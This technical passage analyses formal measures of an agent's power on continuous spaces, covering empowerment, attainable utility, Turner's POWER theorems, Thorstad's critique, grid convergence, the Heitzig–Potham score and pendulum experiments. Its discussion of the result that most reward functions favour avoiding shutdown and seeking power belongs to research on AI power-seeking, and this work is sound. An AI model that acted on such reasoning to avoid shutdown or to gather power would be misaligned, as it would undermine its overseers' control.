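In cell 1 of the finite corridor, for example, the agent can reach cell 2 with any probability between 0.1 and 0.9 on the slippery floor, and with any probability between 0 and 1 on a dry floor. The dry hull contains the slippery one, so the dry floor is at least as good for every goal and for empowerment, which was 1 bit on the dry floor and 0.53 bits on the slippery one.

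Both claims have short proofs. Let the hull of s contain the hull of t.

For attainable utility, the best expected reward from a state under any reward function on outcomes is the highest value over its hull, and enlarging the hull cannot lower that value.

For empowerment, let the agent in t choose its action A′ with the probabilities that achieve capacity. For each A′, an agent in s can draw one of its own action sequences, A, from a mixture that gives the outcome S the same distribution as A′ does in t. Where an exact match exists only as a limit, the agent can get arbitrarily close. S depends on A′ only through A, so I(A′;S) ≤ I(A;S). The left side is the empowerment of t, and the right side is at most the empowerment of s.

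The result for rewards also has a converse. If the hull of s does not contain the hull of t, then t offers some distribution p outside the hull of s. Because the hull of s is closed and convex, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a reward function whose expected value is higher under p than under any distribution available from s. An agent with that goal would do strictly better in t. On a continuum, the same argument yields a bounded, continuous reward function. So s is at least as good as t for every such reward function exactly when the hull of s contains the hull of t.

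*On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* (Nasser, 2017) proves the corresponding results for communication channels with finitely many inputs and outputs. One channel can imitate another by randomising its inputs if and only if its hull contains the other's. An equivalent condition is that the first channel offers at least as high a payoff as the second in every game of a certain kind. The channels must have the same possible outputs but can have different inputs, so agents with different numbers of actions can be compared.

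A limit on effort complicates the proof for empowerment, because the agent in s may be able to imitate the agent in t only by using stronger actions than its budget allows. *Channel Inclusion Beyond Discrete Memoryless Channels* (2021) addresses this problem for channels with additive or Gaussian noise by restricting which imitations count.

Noise can also leave two positions unranked when one had seemed to rank above the other. Suppose the error in a robot's move has a standard deviation of 2% of the distance it travels, and its goal is to stop within 4 millimetres of the 10-centimetre mark. The robot succeeds 95% of the time from the wall, where the standard deviation is 2 millimetres, but about 38% of the time from x = 0.5, where it is 8 millimetres. For a target at 1.4 metres, only the robot at x = 0.5 has a good chance. Neither hull contains the other, so the two positions are now unranked.

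Tarsney also considers a stronger relation, in which the hull of t lies entirely in the interior of the hull of s. Every goal that isn't indifferent between all outcomes then strictly favours s, and the agent would accept some small risk to reach s. This relation almost never holds on a continuum, because it requires that the agent in s can make any small change to the distributions available from t, including moving a little probability to any other place. A robot that cannot reach the far end of the corridor cannot do this, and a noisy robot cannot make changes finer than its noise.

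### What "most reward functions" means

Requiring a comparison to hold for every goal is very strict, and Turner and colleagues require it only for most goals. When the list of states is finite, permuting a reward function changes which state gets which number. The set of all its permuted versions is its orbit. One state has more power than another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members give the first state more power as give the second more. The same definition applies to distributions over reward functions.

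The agent that makes one move along the corridor and then stays put can settle in cell 1 or 2 if it starts from cell 1, and in cell 2, 3 or 4 if it starts from cell 3. Neither set contains the other, but exchanging the labels of cells 1 and 3 turns the first set into {2, 3}, which is a subset of the second. Of the 120 ways to distribute five different rewards among the five cells, cell 3 is the better starting point in 60, cell 1 is better in 30, and they tie in 30.

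The general proof uses the same exchange. Whenever a reward function favours the state with fewer options, exchanging the labels gives a reward function that favours the other state. Different reward functions give different results under this exchange, so a majority of reward functions can never favour the state with fewer options. The argument requires the larger set of options to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one.

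Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice. Their results also compare only two states at a time. Most reward functions may favour B over A, and most may favour C over B, even if most do not rank all three in that order.

The count also depends on how finely the analyst divides the states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows this with an example called Dreamland. In the original model, an agent can enter one of two small rooms or shut down, which is a single state it can never leave. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

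Thorstad finds it plausible to reply that an agent would value all the sheep-counting states similarly, but points out that this reply abandons the counting argument. The objection is especially serious on a continuum, which has no natural list of states. Suppose one robot can settle anywhere in the first two metres of the corridor and another anywhere in the third metre. With ten-centimetre cells, they have 20 and 10 options, so most permutations favour the first robot. If the map uses one-centimetre cells in the third metre, the second robot has 100 options and most permutations favour it instead.

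Thorstad also doubts that permutations predict what agents will do. A person who would help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most permutations of that person's values favour a crime, but adding crimes to the list of options doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. This is a strong objection to using the theorem to forecast behaviour, but a weaker one to using it to describe how many goals a state could serve.

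### Relabelling a continuum

The most obvious replacement for a permutation is any one-to-one relabelling of the points, but this allows too much. The rule that sends x to 1.5 + 2x, which matched the one metre reachable from the wall to the two metres reachable from the middle, makes each reachable set a relabelled copy of the other. Requiring the relabelling to be continuous doesn't help, because this rule is already continuous.

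Allowing only relabellings that preserve length restores the difference. We can swap the first metre of the corridor with the stretch from 2.5 to 3.5 metres and leave everything else in place. The set reachable from the middle then contains a copy of the set reachable from the wall, and no length-preserving relabelling can do the reverse. But this restriction assumes that length is the right base measure. Such relabellings can also match any two regions of equal length, even if one is in scattered pieces, so the resulting order is the ranking by volume. They can cut a smooth reward function into pieces and rearrange them, which produces goals with sudden jumps. There is also no uniform distribution over all these relabellings, so "most" would need a new definition.

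Rigid motions keep smooth goals smooth, but the corridor's only nontrivial rigid motion swaps its two ends. This makes the two walls equal but does not rank a wall against the middle. A circular track has more symmetries. If one picks a rotation or reflection at random, with all angles equally likely, most of the resulting goals will favour the longer of two reachable arcs or favour neither. This works only because angle already provides a measure on the track.

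Empowerment allows another kind of comparison because it does not depend on which outcome is which. Claude Shannon's ordering of channels, which Nasser describes, allows randomising the output as well as the input. Suppose a sensor adds the same noise to every position. If a robot in the middle uses only one metre of its range and an observer subtracts a constant from the reading, the channel is the same as at the wall. The middle therefore has at least as much empowerment at every noise level. The analyst doesn't have to choose a noise level, but does have to assume that the noise is the same in both places.

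Later work on decision-makers suggests a way around the problem for states but does not solve it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the permutation argument to agents that don't choose optimally. It calls a decision-maker retargetable if permuting its parameters, such as its reward function, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. The result covers agents that accept any outcome above a threshold, and even agents that seek the worst outcome. If one set contains n separate copies of another, at least n times as many permutations make the agent favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one.

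The definition still uses permutations of a finite number of items. Turner and Tadepalli say their main theorem does not assume a finite environment, but that they don't see how to apply it to partially observable problems with infinitely many states. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which builds on their definitions, also assumes a finite state space.

One of their examples permutes item rewards instead of states. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, they consider rewards that add a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch or amulet the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can get only a key, while one who explores three more rooms can also get a sword. Swapping the rewards for keys and swords can therefore make an agent leave the first room when it would otherwise have stayed, provided its learning algorithm explores well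 enough.

This argument permutes only four numbers, so it could also work if the game's states formed a continuum. The analyst would need a list of features whose weights can sensibly be exchanged, rather than a base measure over states. Keys and swords are plausible candidates, but metres travelled and percentage of battery charge are less so, because the effect of exchanging their weights depends on the units.

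### The cost of leaving states unranked

Tarsney proves that no measure-free ranking can compare every pair of agents, even when the list of outcomes is finite. The proof uses two agents with different kinds of control over four possible outcomes. The first can rule out any one outcome, and chance then picks evenly among the other three. The second can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

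| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if three outcomes are good | 1 | 0.83 |
| Chance of success if one outcome is good | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 0.42 | 0.21 |

An agent that considers many outcomes good prefers the first kind of control, while one that considers few outcomes good prefers the second. Permutations cannot rank the two kinds because they change which outcomes are good but not how many. Empowerment does rank them, but an agent with only one good outcome would have reason to reject the ranking.

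Unranked pairs are common in the continuous corridor. If the agent makes one noiseless move of up to a metre, inclusion ranks two positions only if both are in the first metre or both are in the last. The chance of this is 8% for two positions drawn uniformly by length, and the chance that inclusion ranks them rises to 32% with two moves, 68% with three and 92% with four. With five moves, the agent can reach the whole corridor from anywhere, so all positions tie.

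Tarsney argues that the gaps matter less near the top. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty ranks at least as high as every other agent by inclusion, and one that comes close is nearly as well placed. Tarsney adds that such power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough, as we do on a continuum. In a world where gaining one option usually means losing another, inclusion can rank far fewer agents against each other.

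A more practical objection is that engineers who want to use power in a robot's objective need a number, and measure-free comparisons leave some states unranked. For example, attainable utility preservation, which Turner (2022) presents in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, weighs a penalty against the reward for the task. Forbidding any action that removes something from the reachable set would avoid the need for a number, but it would also prevent the robot from crossing a room. A robot that moves from x = 2 to x = 2.5, for instance, can no longer reach x = 1.2 in one move, so the rule would forbid that step.

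A compromise is to specify a range of measures and accept the comparisons on which they all agree. The middle of the corridor has two metres within reach and the wall has one, so the middle ranks at least as high under every measure that weights no part of the corridor more than twice as heavily, per metre, as any other. When the middle is compared with x = 0.5, which has 1.5 metres within reach, the maximum ratio of weights is one and a third. An engineer may be able to justify such a limit without being able to justify one exact weighting.

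## Whether scores converge as the grid is refined

Engineers often compute a power score for a continuous space by cutting the space into cells and applying the finite formula. They can check how much the grid affects the score by halving the cells and computing it again. If the score keeps changing as the cells shrink, the grid is part of what the score measures, not just a tool for the calculation.

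A single state's score may not approach a limit as the grid is refined. The difference between two states' scores can approach a limit even when both scores grow without bound, and that difference is enough to choose between the states. A limit may also depend on the base measure, so making the cells equally wide in another coordinate could give a different value.

Suppose an agent can aim at any part of a track one metre long. With noise, its outcome falls at random within a 10-centimetre stretch that the agent can place anywhere on the track. The last column of the table gives Heitzig and Potham's score, which raises the agent's chance of attaining each goal to the power ζ and adds up the results. Here each grid cell is a goal and ζ = 2.

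| Cell width | Cells within reach, no noise, in bits | Empowerment, with noise | Heitzig–Potham score, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 cm | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 1 cm | 6.64 | 3.32 | 0 |
| 1 mm | 9.97 | 3.32 | −3.32 |

The three scores agree on coarse grids. As the grid is refined, the count keeps rising, empowerment stays the same, and the Heitzig–Potham score falls below zero.

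### Empowerment with noise

Ten stretches of 10 centimetres fit on the track without overlapping, so the agent has log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of empowerment. Finer cells don't increase this value, because they only show where the outcome randomly fell within the stretch.

Empowerment behaves this way in general. For continuous variables, mathematicians define mutual information as the supremum, or least upper bound, of its values over all ways of cutting both ranges into finitely many cells. Austin (2018) sets out the classical results in *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures*. Cutting cells into smaller ones never lowers the mutual information. By a theorem of Dobrushin, the values approach the same limit along any family of grids that meets two conditions: any two grids in the family have a common refinement in it, and the grids together generate all the measurable regions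 of the space. Repeatedly halving intervals meets both conditions. Gelfand, Kolmogorov, Yaglom and Perez proved that the limit equals an integral that involves no grid.

This extends to empowerment, which is the maximum mutual information over all distributions of the agent's actions. Let C be the empowerment on the continuum. For any number below C, some distribution over actions gives mutual information above that number, and it still does on a fine enough grid. Empowerment on the grid cannot exceed C, because rounding an outcome cannot add information, so it converges to C as the grid is refined.

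The limit depends on the noise and the constraints on the agent's actions, but not on the base measure, because the theorem does not require cells of equal width.

With Gaussian noise, empowerment approaches its limit gradually as the grid is refined. Suppose a robot has two actions that aim at points two centimetres apart, and the noise in where it lands has a standard deviation of one centimetre. If a single cell edge lies midway between the targets, empowerment is 0.37 bits. Adding edges every centimetre, which makes the cells as wide as the noise's standard deviation, raises it to 0.46 bits, and the limit as the cells shrink is 0.49 bits.

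Refining the grid can lower the score if the new grid does not keep the old edges. Suppose two noiseless actions lead to 4.5 and 5.5 centimetres. Cells of five centimetres separate the outcomes and give a score of 1 bit, while cells of three centimetres put both outcomes between 3 and 6 and give a score of 0. Such dips disappear as the cells shrink because mutual information is semi-continuous, a property that *Entropy and dimension of disintegrations of stationary measures* (2019) states alongside Dobrushin's theorem. As the rounding error goes to zero, the information in the rounded outcomes is, in the limit, at least as large as the information in the exact ones.

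Even with noise, empowerment can grow without limit as the grid is refined. Suppose a robot has a brake that stops it exactly on target one time in ten, while the other nine attempts scatter over several centimetres. *Achieving the Fundamental Limit of Lossless Analog Compression via Polarization* (2023) shows that, for such mixtures, entropy on a fine grid grows in proportion to the weight of the continuous part. Each halving of the cells therefore adds 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the outcome once the action is known. If the agent spreads its targets evenly, each halving adds a full bit to the total uncertainty. The rare exact stops thus increase empowerment by 0.1 bits with every halving.

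A finite limit can also be uninformative. In a noiseless system with a finite list of actions, empowerment usually converges to the same maximum in every state, so the differences between states go to zero.

Analysts often put the actions on a grid too. Refining that grid also raises the score towards C, but a small number of actions may be enough to reach it. *Convex programming in optimal control and information theory* (2017) notes that the best distribution over a continuous range of inputs typically uses only finitely many of them. On the one-metre track, ten evenly spaced aims achieve the full 3.32 bits.

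The convergence theorem assumes exact probabilities, so it offers no protection against cells that are too fine for the available samples.

Averages over uncertain starting states need more care. They use conditional mutual information, the information that actions carry about outcomes once the agent knows its starting state. In an example from Austin, the order of refinement matters. Let X and Y be independent, infinite strings of random bits, and let Z contain both. Z already determines Y, so X adds no information about Y once Z is known, and the conditional mutual information is zero.

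Now suppose the grid records the first 2n bits of X and of Y. For Z, it records the first n bits of X and whether the bits of X and Y match in each of the 2n positions. Given this description of Z, the last n bits of X determine the last n bits of Y, so the calculation gives n bits. This result grows without limit as the grids become finer, although the true value is zero. An analyst can avoid the error by refining the description of the starting state first, or by scoring exact starting states one at a time.

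### Counts, entropy and dimension

Without noise, the number of reachable cells grows forever. A region of volume V in d dimensions contains about V/ε^d cells of width ε, so the logarithm of the count is about

log₂ V + d log₂(1/ε).

Each time the cell width ε is halved, the score of a state in a d-dimensional space rises by d bits, so scores diverge as the grid is refined. Differences between scores can remain fixed. In the corridor, the middle has twice as many cells within reach as the wall at every resolution, so its score is always one bit higher.

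The mathematician Alfréd Rényi proved the corresponding result for entropy. Let X be a random point with density f, and let X_ε be the cell that contains it. Then, as ε goes to zero,

H(X_ε) + d log₂ ε → h(X),

where h is differential entropy. The reason is that a small cell near x has probability of about f(x)ε^d. The negative logarithm of this is −log₂ f(x) − d log₂ ε. Averaged over X, the first term gives the differential entropy, and the second is the same for every cell. *Typicality for stratified measures* (2022) lists the conditions: X must have a density, and both the differential entropy and the entropy of the rounded variable must be finite. *Variations on a Theme by Massey* (2021) gives a short proof for densities that are continuous within each cell.

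If an agent spreads its outcomes evenly over what it can reach, its score, minus the part that grows with resolution, converges to the log-volume that Daubt and Redder use. The same holds for counts of reachable cells if the boundary of the reachable region has zero volume. Without that condition, a set of isolated reachable points could be scattered so densely that every cell contained one, and the grid would count the whole region as reachable.

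Refinement does not remove the effect of the base measure. Suppose the analyst makes the cells in the first metre of the corridor half as wide as the others and halves all the cells at each refinement. The agent at the wall can then always reach as many cells as the agent in the middle, so the difference between their scores converges to zero instead of the one bit found with equal cells. Both grids give stable results, so convergence does not show which grid is right.

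When two reachable sets differ in dimension, even the difference between their scores diverges as the grid is refined. This happens, for example, with a robot on two metres of straight rail and one that can roam a square with sides of half a metre.

| Cell width | Rail | Square | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 7.64 bits | 11.29 bits | 3.64 bits |
| 1 mm | 10.97 bits | 17.93 bits | 6.97 bits |

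Each halving adds one bit for the rail and two for the square. However long the rail is, the square eventually scores higher.

Rényi's information dimension measures this rate of growth. It is the limit of H(X_ε) divided by log₂(1/ε) as ε goes to 0. For evenly spread outcomes, it is 1 for the rail and 2 for the square. It can also be a fraction, such as 1/2 for a robot that parks exactly at its dock half the time and otherwise stops at a random point along a metre of track.

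Some reachable sets have a fractional dimension too. Suppose a controller makes an endless series of left-or-right adjustments, each a third the size of the one before. The possible final positions have zero total length, and the number of grid cells they occupy doubles each time ε shrinks to a third, which adds about 0.63 bits per halving of ε. For some other distributions the ratio does not converge, and *On the Information Dimension of Stochastic Processes* (2017) then uses an upper and a lower dimension.

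A reachable set can also combine pieces of different dimensions. If a robot can move anywhere in the half-metre square or leave it along a 100-metre rail, the rail contributes 80% of the reachable cells when cells are one centimetre wide, but only 4% when they are a tenth of a millimetre wide. The score corrected for two dimensions converges to the logarithm of the square's area, so the rail does not affect the limit.

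For thin sets, shifting the grid can also change the corrected limit, as Koliander, Pichler and colleagues (2015) point out in *Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables*. For example, a rail at 45 degrees may run exactly through the corners of the cells. If the grid slides sideways by half a cell, the rail passes through twice as many cells, with half as much of its length in each. The score rises by one bit, and the difference remains as the cells shrink if the rail keeps the same position relative to them.

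Choosing the best cells for each set avoids this. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov defined the ε-entropy of a set as the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of pieces, each at most 2ε across, that cover it. They also defined its ε-capacity, which *Fredholm integral equations of the first kind and topological information theory* (2016) gives as the logarithm of the largest number of points in the set that are all more than ε apart. With ε = 1 cm, a two-metre rail at any angle needs 100 pieces and has room for 200 such points, so its ε-entropy is 6.64 bits and its ε-capacity is 7.64 bits.

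The ε-capacity resembles empowerment without probabilities. *Information without rolling dice* (2015) describes it as a limit on how much information one can send despite disturbances, in a deterministic setting. It suits an engineer who knows the largest possible sensor error but not how often errors of each size occur. However, it still diverges as ε goes to zero, and it needs a metric to determine which points are more than ε apart.

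Koliander and colleagues try to remove the grid. For a random point on a thin set, they compute the entropy from the point's density relative to the set's own length or area. Outcomes spread evenly along two metres of rail then have an entropy of log₂ 2 = 1 bit, whatever the rail's angle. Outcomes spread evenly over the half-metre square have an entropy of log₂ 0.25 = −2 bits. These entropies can be compared between two rails or between two squares, but not between a rail and a square, because length and area have no common unit.

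### Attainable utility

Attainable utility usually converges if the reward function is fixed before the grid is chosen. *Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces* (2015) gives explicit bounds on how fast finite approximations of continuous decision problems improve as the number of states grows. These bounds apply to compact state spaces, such as a corridor that includes both end points.

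Suppose the reward changes by at most 1 per metre and γ = 0.9. Replacing each position by the centre of its one-centimetre cell changes the reward by at most 0.005 at every step, and the return by at most 0.005/(1 − 0.9) = 0.05. Rounding the transitions adds another error, which also shrinks as the cells shrink if the transitions vary smoothly enough. *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) bounds both the error in the computed value and the loss from using the grid's best policy in the original problem.

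An average over many reward functions also converges if they are all continuous and share a bound. The limit then depends on the distribution over reward functions but not on the grid. Drawing a new independent reward for every cell does not meet this condition, because each refinement changes the set of possible goals. This is why those scores all drifted towards the same maximum.

The goal of reaching one particular cell also changes with the grid, because the target shrinks. Suppose a robot's moves have a standard deviation of one centimetre, the robot can try again at every step, and γ = 0.9. The discounted probability of hitting a chosen cell is 0.78 if the cell is one centimetre wide, 0.26 at one millimetre and 0.03 at a tenth of a millimetre. For the same reason, the relative reachability penalty of Krakovna and colleagues disappears in a noisy continuous space as the grid is refined.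 The Heitzig–Potham score has the same problem when every cell is a goal.

### The Heitzig–Potham score on a fine grid

Heitzig and Potham state their formula for finite models only, so its behaviour on a continuum has to be calculated. For a single choice by a fully rational person whose goals are the individual outcomes, their score is

log₂ Σ max Pr(s|a)^ζ,

where the sum runs over outcomes s and the maximum over actions a.

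Now let the outcomes be cells of width ε in d dimensions, and let p(x|a) be the density of outcomes after action a. If the densities are regular enough, the best chance of hitting a small cell near x is about ε^d × sup p(x|a), where sup denotes the least upper bound over actions. Raising this to the power ζ gives a factor of ε^(dζ). A unit of volume contains 1/ε^d cells, so the sum is approximately

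ε^(d(ζ−1)) × ∫ (sup p(x|a))^ζ dx.

Only the factor in front of the integral depends on ε, so each halving of the cell width lowers the score by d(ζ − 1) bits.

On the one-metre track with 10-centimetre noise, the highest density is 10 everywhere. With ζ = 2, the sum is 100ε, which is 10 for cells of 0.1 metres, 1 for 0.01 and 0.1 for 0.001. These sums give the scores in the first table, 3.32, 0 and −3.32 bits. With ζ = 1, the sum is 10 at every cell size, so the score stays at 3.32 bits.

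With ζ = 2, the score is highest when the cells are as wide as the noise, because wider cells give the person fewer goals and narrower ones make each goal harder to reach. Cells 20 centimetres wide and cells 5 centimetres wide both give 2.32 bits. Without noise, the person can reach any cell with certainty, so the score equals the logarithm of the number of cells and grows without limit as the cells shrink. With any fixed amount of this noise, however small, the score eventually falls towards −∞.

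The difference between two scores can converge even when the scores themselves do not. With the same noise, an agent in the middle of the corridor scores one bit more than an agent at the wall on every fine grid of equal cells. If the cells in the first metre are half as wide as the rest, however, the gap becomes two bits. The same change removed the gap between the counts, because narrower cells raise a count but lower this score. When the outcomes differ in dimension, the difference diverges. Each time the cell width is halved, a person choosing places in a plane loses two bits and a person choosing places along a line loses one, so refinement favours the line under this score and the plane under a count.

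The calculation agrees with a known theorem when the person has no influence and a single distribution p governs the outcome. The score is then (1 − ζ) times the Rényi entropy of order ζ, a generalisation of Shannon's entropy defined by

H_ζ = log₂(Σ p(s)^ζ)/(1 − ζ).

*High-resolution scalar quantization with Rényi entropy constraint* (2010) attributes the limit of Rényi entropy on fine grids to Rényi and Csiszár. In one dimension, each halving of the cell width adds one bit to this entropy, as it does to Shannon entropy, so the score falls by ζ − 1 bits.

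At ζ = 1 the score has a limit that does not depend on the base measure. The score is then the same expression as maximal leakage, a quantity from privacy research that *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) develops. *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) gives its continuous form, log₂ ∫ sup p(x|a) dx. For the robot with two actions two centimetres apart, the limit is 0.75 bits, compared with 0.49 for empowerment. A grid with a single edge midway between the targets already gives 0.75.

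However, Heitzig and Potham's axiom on reliability requires ζ > 1. Even with ζ = 1.1, the score in one dimension falls by a tenth of a bit each time the cell width is halved. So when every cell is a goal, a measure that prefers reliable outcomes has no finite limit under this kind of noise.

Their full model prevents negative scores by requiring every state to belong to at least one goal, a condition they drop when comparing the score with empowerment. If each state is a goal, the person's current state adds 1 to the sum. On the one-metre track, with almost no discounting, the scores become log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits with 10-centimetre cells, log₂ 2 = 1 bit with one-centimetre cells and log₂ 1.1 = 0.14 bits with one-millimetre cells. The scores now converge, but with this kind of noise they converge to zero for every state. The difference between the middle of the corridor and the wall also shrinks,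 from 0.93 bits to 0.58 and then 0.13 over the same three grids.

These results support Heitzig and Potham's 2025 warning about using single final states as goals when someone might refine the world model. Replacing the sum with an average does not help. When each cell is weighted by its width, the score on the one-metre track without noise is 0 bits at every resolution. With noise and ζ = 2, it falls from 0 bits with 10-centimetre cells to −6.64 bits with one-centimetre cells.

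A better remedy is to fix the size of the goals before choosing the grid. If the goals are the ten 10-centimetre sections of the track, the score stays at 3.32 bits however finely the analyst divides each section. With ζ = 2, 5-centimetre goals would give 2.32 bits. The analyst therefore still has to choose a width, but can base it on what people care about rather than on how fine a grid the computer's memory allows.

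### Limits of the scores

In the table, d is the number of dimensions in which outcomes vary. The Heitzig–Potham rows apply when each cell is a goal and outcomes have a density.

| Score | Score of one state | Difference between two states | Does the base measure affect the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable cells in bits, no noise | Rises by d bits per halving | Converges if dimensions match | Yes |
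| Log-volume, for positive volumes | Converges | Converges | Yes |
| Empowerment, with enough noise and limited actions | Converges | Converges | No |
| Empowerment, no noise, finite list of actions | Converges | Converges, often to zero | No |
| Attainable utility, one continuous reward function | Converges | Converges | No |
| Average optimal value, continuous random rewards | Converges | Converges | Only through the choice of rewards |
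| POWER, independent bounded rewards in each cell | Converges to the maximum | Converges to zero | No |
| Heitzig–Potham, ζ = 1, one choice | Converges | Converges | No |
| Heitzig–Potham, ζ > 1, one choice | Falls by d(ζ − 1) bits per halving | Converges if dimensions match | Yes |
| Heitzig–Potham, ζ > 1, current state also a goal | Converges to zero | Converges to zero | No |

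## Whether rankings survive a change of resolution

An engineer who uses a power score to steer a robot has to compute it at a particular cell width or noise level rather than in the limit. Even if the gap between two states' scores converges as the grid is refined, the state with the higher score on a fine grid may have the lower score on a grid coarse enough for the engineer to use. Such ranking reversals matter more than a shift in the scores, because a controller that seeks power acts on the ranking.

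### Reach in one direction and movement in several

Suppose a robot can reach any point on a straight 10-metre line from one state, and any point in a one-metre square from another. With cells of width ε, the line contains 10/ε cells and the square contains 1/ε².

| Cell width | Cells on the line | Cells in the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 50 | 25 |
| 0.1 m | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 m | 1,000 | 10,000 |

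The line scores one bit more on the coarsest grid, and the square scores 3.32 bits more on the finest. They tie when the cell width equals the area of the square divided by the length of the line.

The ranking can reverse even when the line has some width. Suppose the robot on the line can also move 5 centimetres sideways, so that it can reach a strip with an area of half a square metre. If the strip fits within one row of 20-centimetre cells, it still covers 50 cells and the square covers 25. With one-centimetre cells, the strip covers 5,000 and the square 10,000. Because both sets now have two dimensions, the gap settles at one bit in favour of the square as the cells shrink, but the 20-centimetre grid ranks the strip higher.

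Noise can reverse a ranking in the same way. In a Gaussian channel, the gain is how far the state moves per unit of action. Suppose the squared gains in two independent directions are 4 and 0 in state A, and 1 and 1 in state B. Let R be the action budget divided by the noise variance. Empowerment in A is then ½ log₂(1 + 4R) bits. In B, the best plan splits the budget equally between the two directions, which gives log₂(1 + R/2) bits.

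| Power-to-noise ratio R | State A, one strong direction | State B, two weaker directions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.04 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 12 | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |
| 100 | 4.32 bits | 5.67 bits |

Raising R from 4 to 100 is equivalent to dividing the standard deviation of the noise by five. An engineer could therefore reverse the ranking by assuming a better sensor, without changing the robot or its surroundings.

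Both reversals have the same cause. When measurement is coarse, short movements are indistinguishable, so the score depends mostly on how far the agent can go in its best direction. As measurement gets finer, every direction offers many distinguishable outcomes. The counts for independent directions multiply, so the state with more of these directions eventually scores higher.

Some rankings hold at every noise level. Suppose we list the gains in each of two states from largest to smallest. If every gain in one state is at least as large as its counterpart in the other, that state has at least as much empowerment for every R, because the agent there can divide its budget as the other agent does and get at least as many bits from each direction. The ranking can reverse only if one state has the larger gain in its best direction and the other has larger gains elsewhere.

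### The pendulum experiments

Salge and colleagues found such reversals in their 2012 study of a simulated pendulum that a motor can accelerate in either direction. Most of their maps show each state's empowerment over four actions, each lasting a time step Δt, so the agent looked 4Δt ahead.

A useful map required a horizon of at least three steps. In the equations used, a push changes the speed in the first step and the angle in the second, and the effect of gravity changes with the new angle only in the third. With a shorter horizon, the estimated effect of a push is the same in every state, so the map is flat.

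To see how a robot would act on these scores, they started the pendulum hanging at rest and updated the simulation 100 times a second. At each update, the controller considered several evenly spaced motor settings and calculated where each would take the pendulum if held for half a second. It then used the setting that led to the highest empowerment. In a typical run with a weak motor, the pendulum swung higher and higher, then slowed near the top and came to rest there. The scores ranged only from 0.20 to 0.33 bits, so even in the best state the agent could not reliably distinguish two outcomes.

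Salge and colleagues also made maps by sorting outcomes into bins. They used 36 angle bins of 10 degrees each and varied the number of speed bins. When they ignored speed, one-step empowerment followed a simple wave as the angle changed. With two speed bins, one for each direction of movement, the map began to show more structure. With 20 speed bins, it resembled the map from the Monte Carlo method, which models outcomes as Gaussian distributions.

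The resemblance suggests that binning approaches a stable map as the bins become finer, although the comparison was only visual. The coarse maps may still be right for an agent that can't sense speed, since it would have less empowerment than one that can, and its best states might be different.

The linear Gaussian method was harder to compare with the Monte Carlo method because the two have different settings. Salge and colleagues compared Monte Carlo maps for one, two and three steps of 0.2 seconds with linear maps for several combinations of time step and action budget P. For suitable combinations, most of the peaks and troughs were in the same places, and controllers using the two methods behaved similarly.

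The maps changed more when Salge and colleagues increased the budget. With Δt = 0.7 seconds, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and with enough power the controller left the pendulum there. They attribute the inversion to the same trade-off as in the example of states A and B.

The controller was run over a grid of settings, with the time step Δt and the budget P each ranging from 0.1 to 1.5. The pendulum balanced at the top with some combinations, kept oscillating with others and stayed at the bottom with the rest. For every budget, it balanced with at least one time step, so a failure with the same budget and another time step came from the map of empowerment, not from a lack of strength.

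With very short time steps, the map still gave the top a high score, but the controller pushed straight towards it until gravity balanced the motor, and the pendulum got stuck at that point. With somewhat longer steps, the pendulum sometimes passed the top too fast and swung all the way round. At Δt = 1.5 seconds, the linear approximation produced fine stripes in the map that also seemed to harm control.

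### Approximation error and real dependence

Salge and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the empowerment maps change. Long steps and strong actions increase the error of the linear approximation. A stronger motor or a longer horizon also gives the agent different options, so its true empowerment may differ. An event just beyond a short horizon, such as the agent's destruction, could change the whole map once the horizon is long enough to include it.

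They suspected that the inversion reflected a real change, because it occurred at roughly the point where the motor became strong enough to lift the pendulum without swinging it first. In their later introduction to empowerment, Salge and colleagues summarise this reading as "if in doubt, use a bigger hammer". A weak agent has to find a favourable position, while a strong one can stay at the bottom because it can reach the other states from there.

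This explanation is plausible, but the point at which the linear model inverts depends only on the ratio of the budget to the noise variance. With noise ten times smaller, a motor a tenth as strong would produce the same inversion, yet it might be too weak to lift the pendulum.

The time step can also create an inversion, as a calculation with the published three-step matrix shows. The pendulum is about 2.5 metres long and receives three pushes of half a second each, with noise of equal size in angle and speed. The matrix comes from equations that hold speed and the pull of gravity constant during each step. The table compares its results with those from the exact solution for small swings, using the capacity formula with squared gains.

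| Power-to-noise ratio | Top, approximate | Bottom, approximate | Top, exact | Bottom, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 bits | 0.32 bits | 1.99 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 100 | 4.11 bits | 4.31 bits | 5.35 bits | 3.30 bits |

In the approximate version, the top and bottom positions swap ranks at a ratio of about 45. At the top, the first two pushes move the pendulum's state in exactly the same direction, so the outcomes lie close to a line. At the bottom, they move it in different directions, so the outcomes cover a larger area and the score is higher once the noise is small enough. In the exact version, the outcomes cover a larger area at the top, which has the higher score at both ratios.

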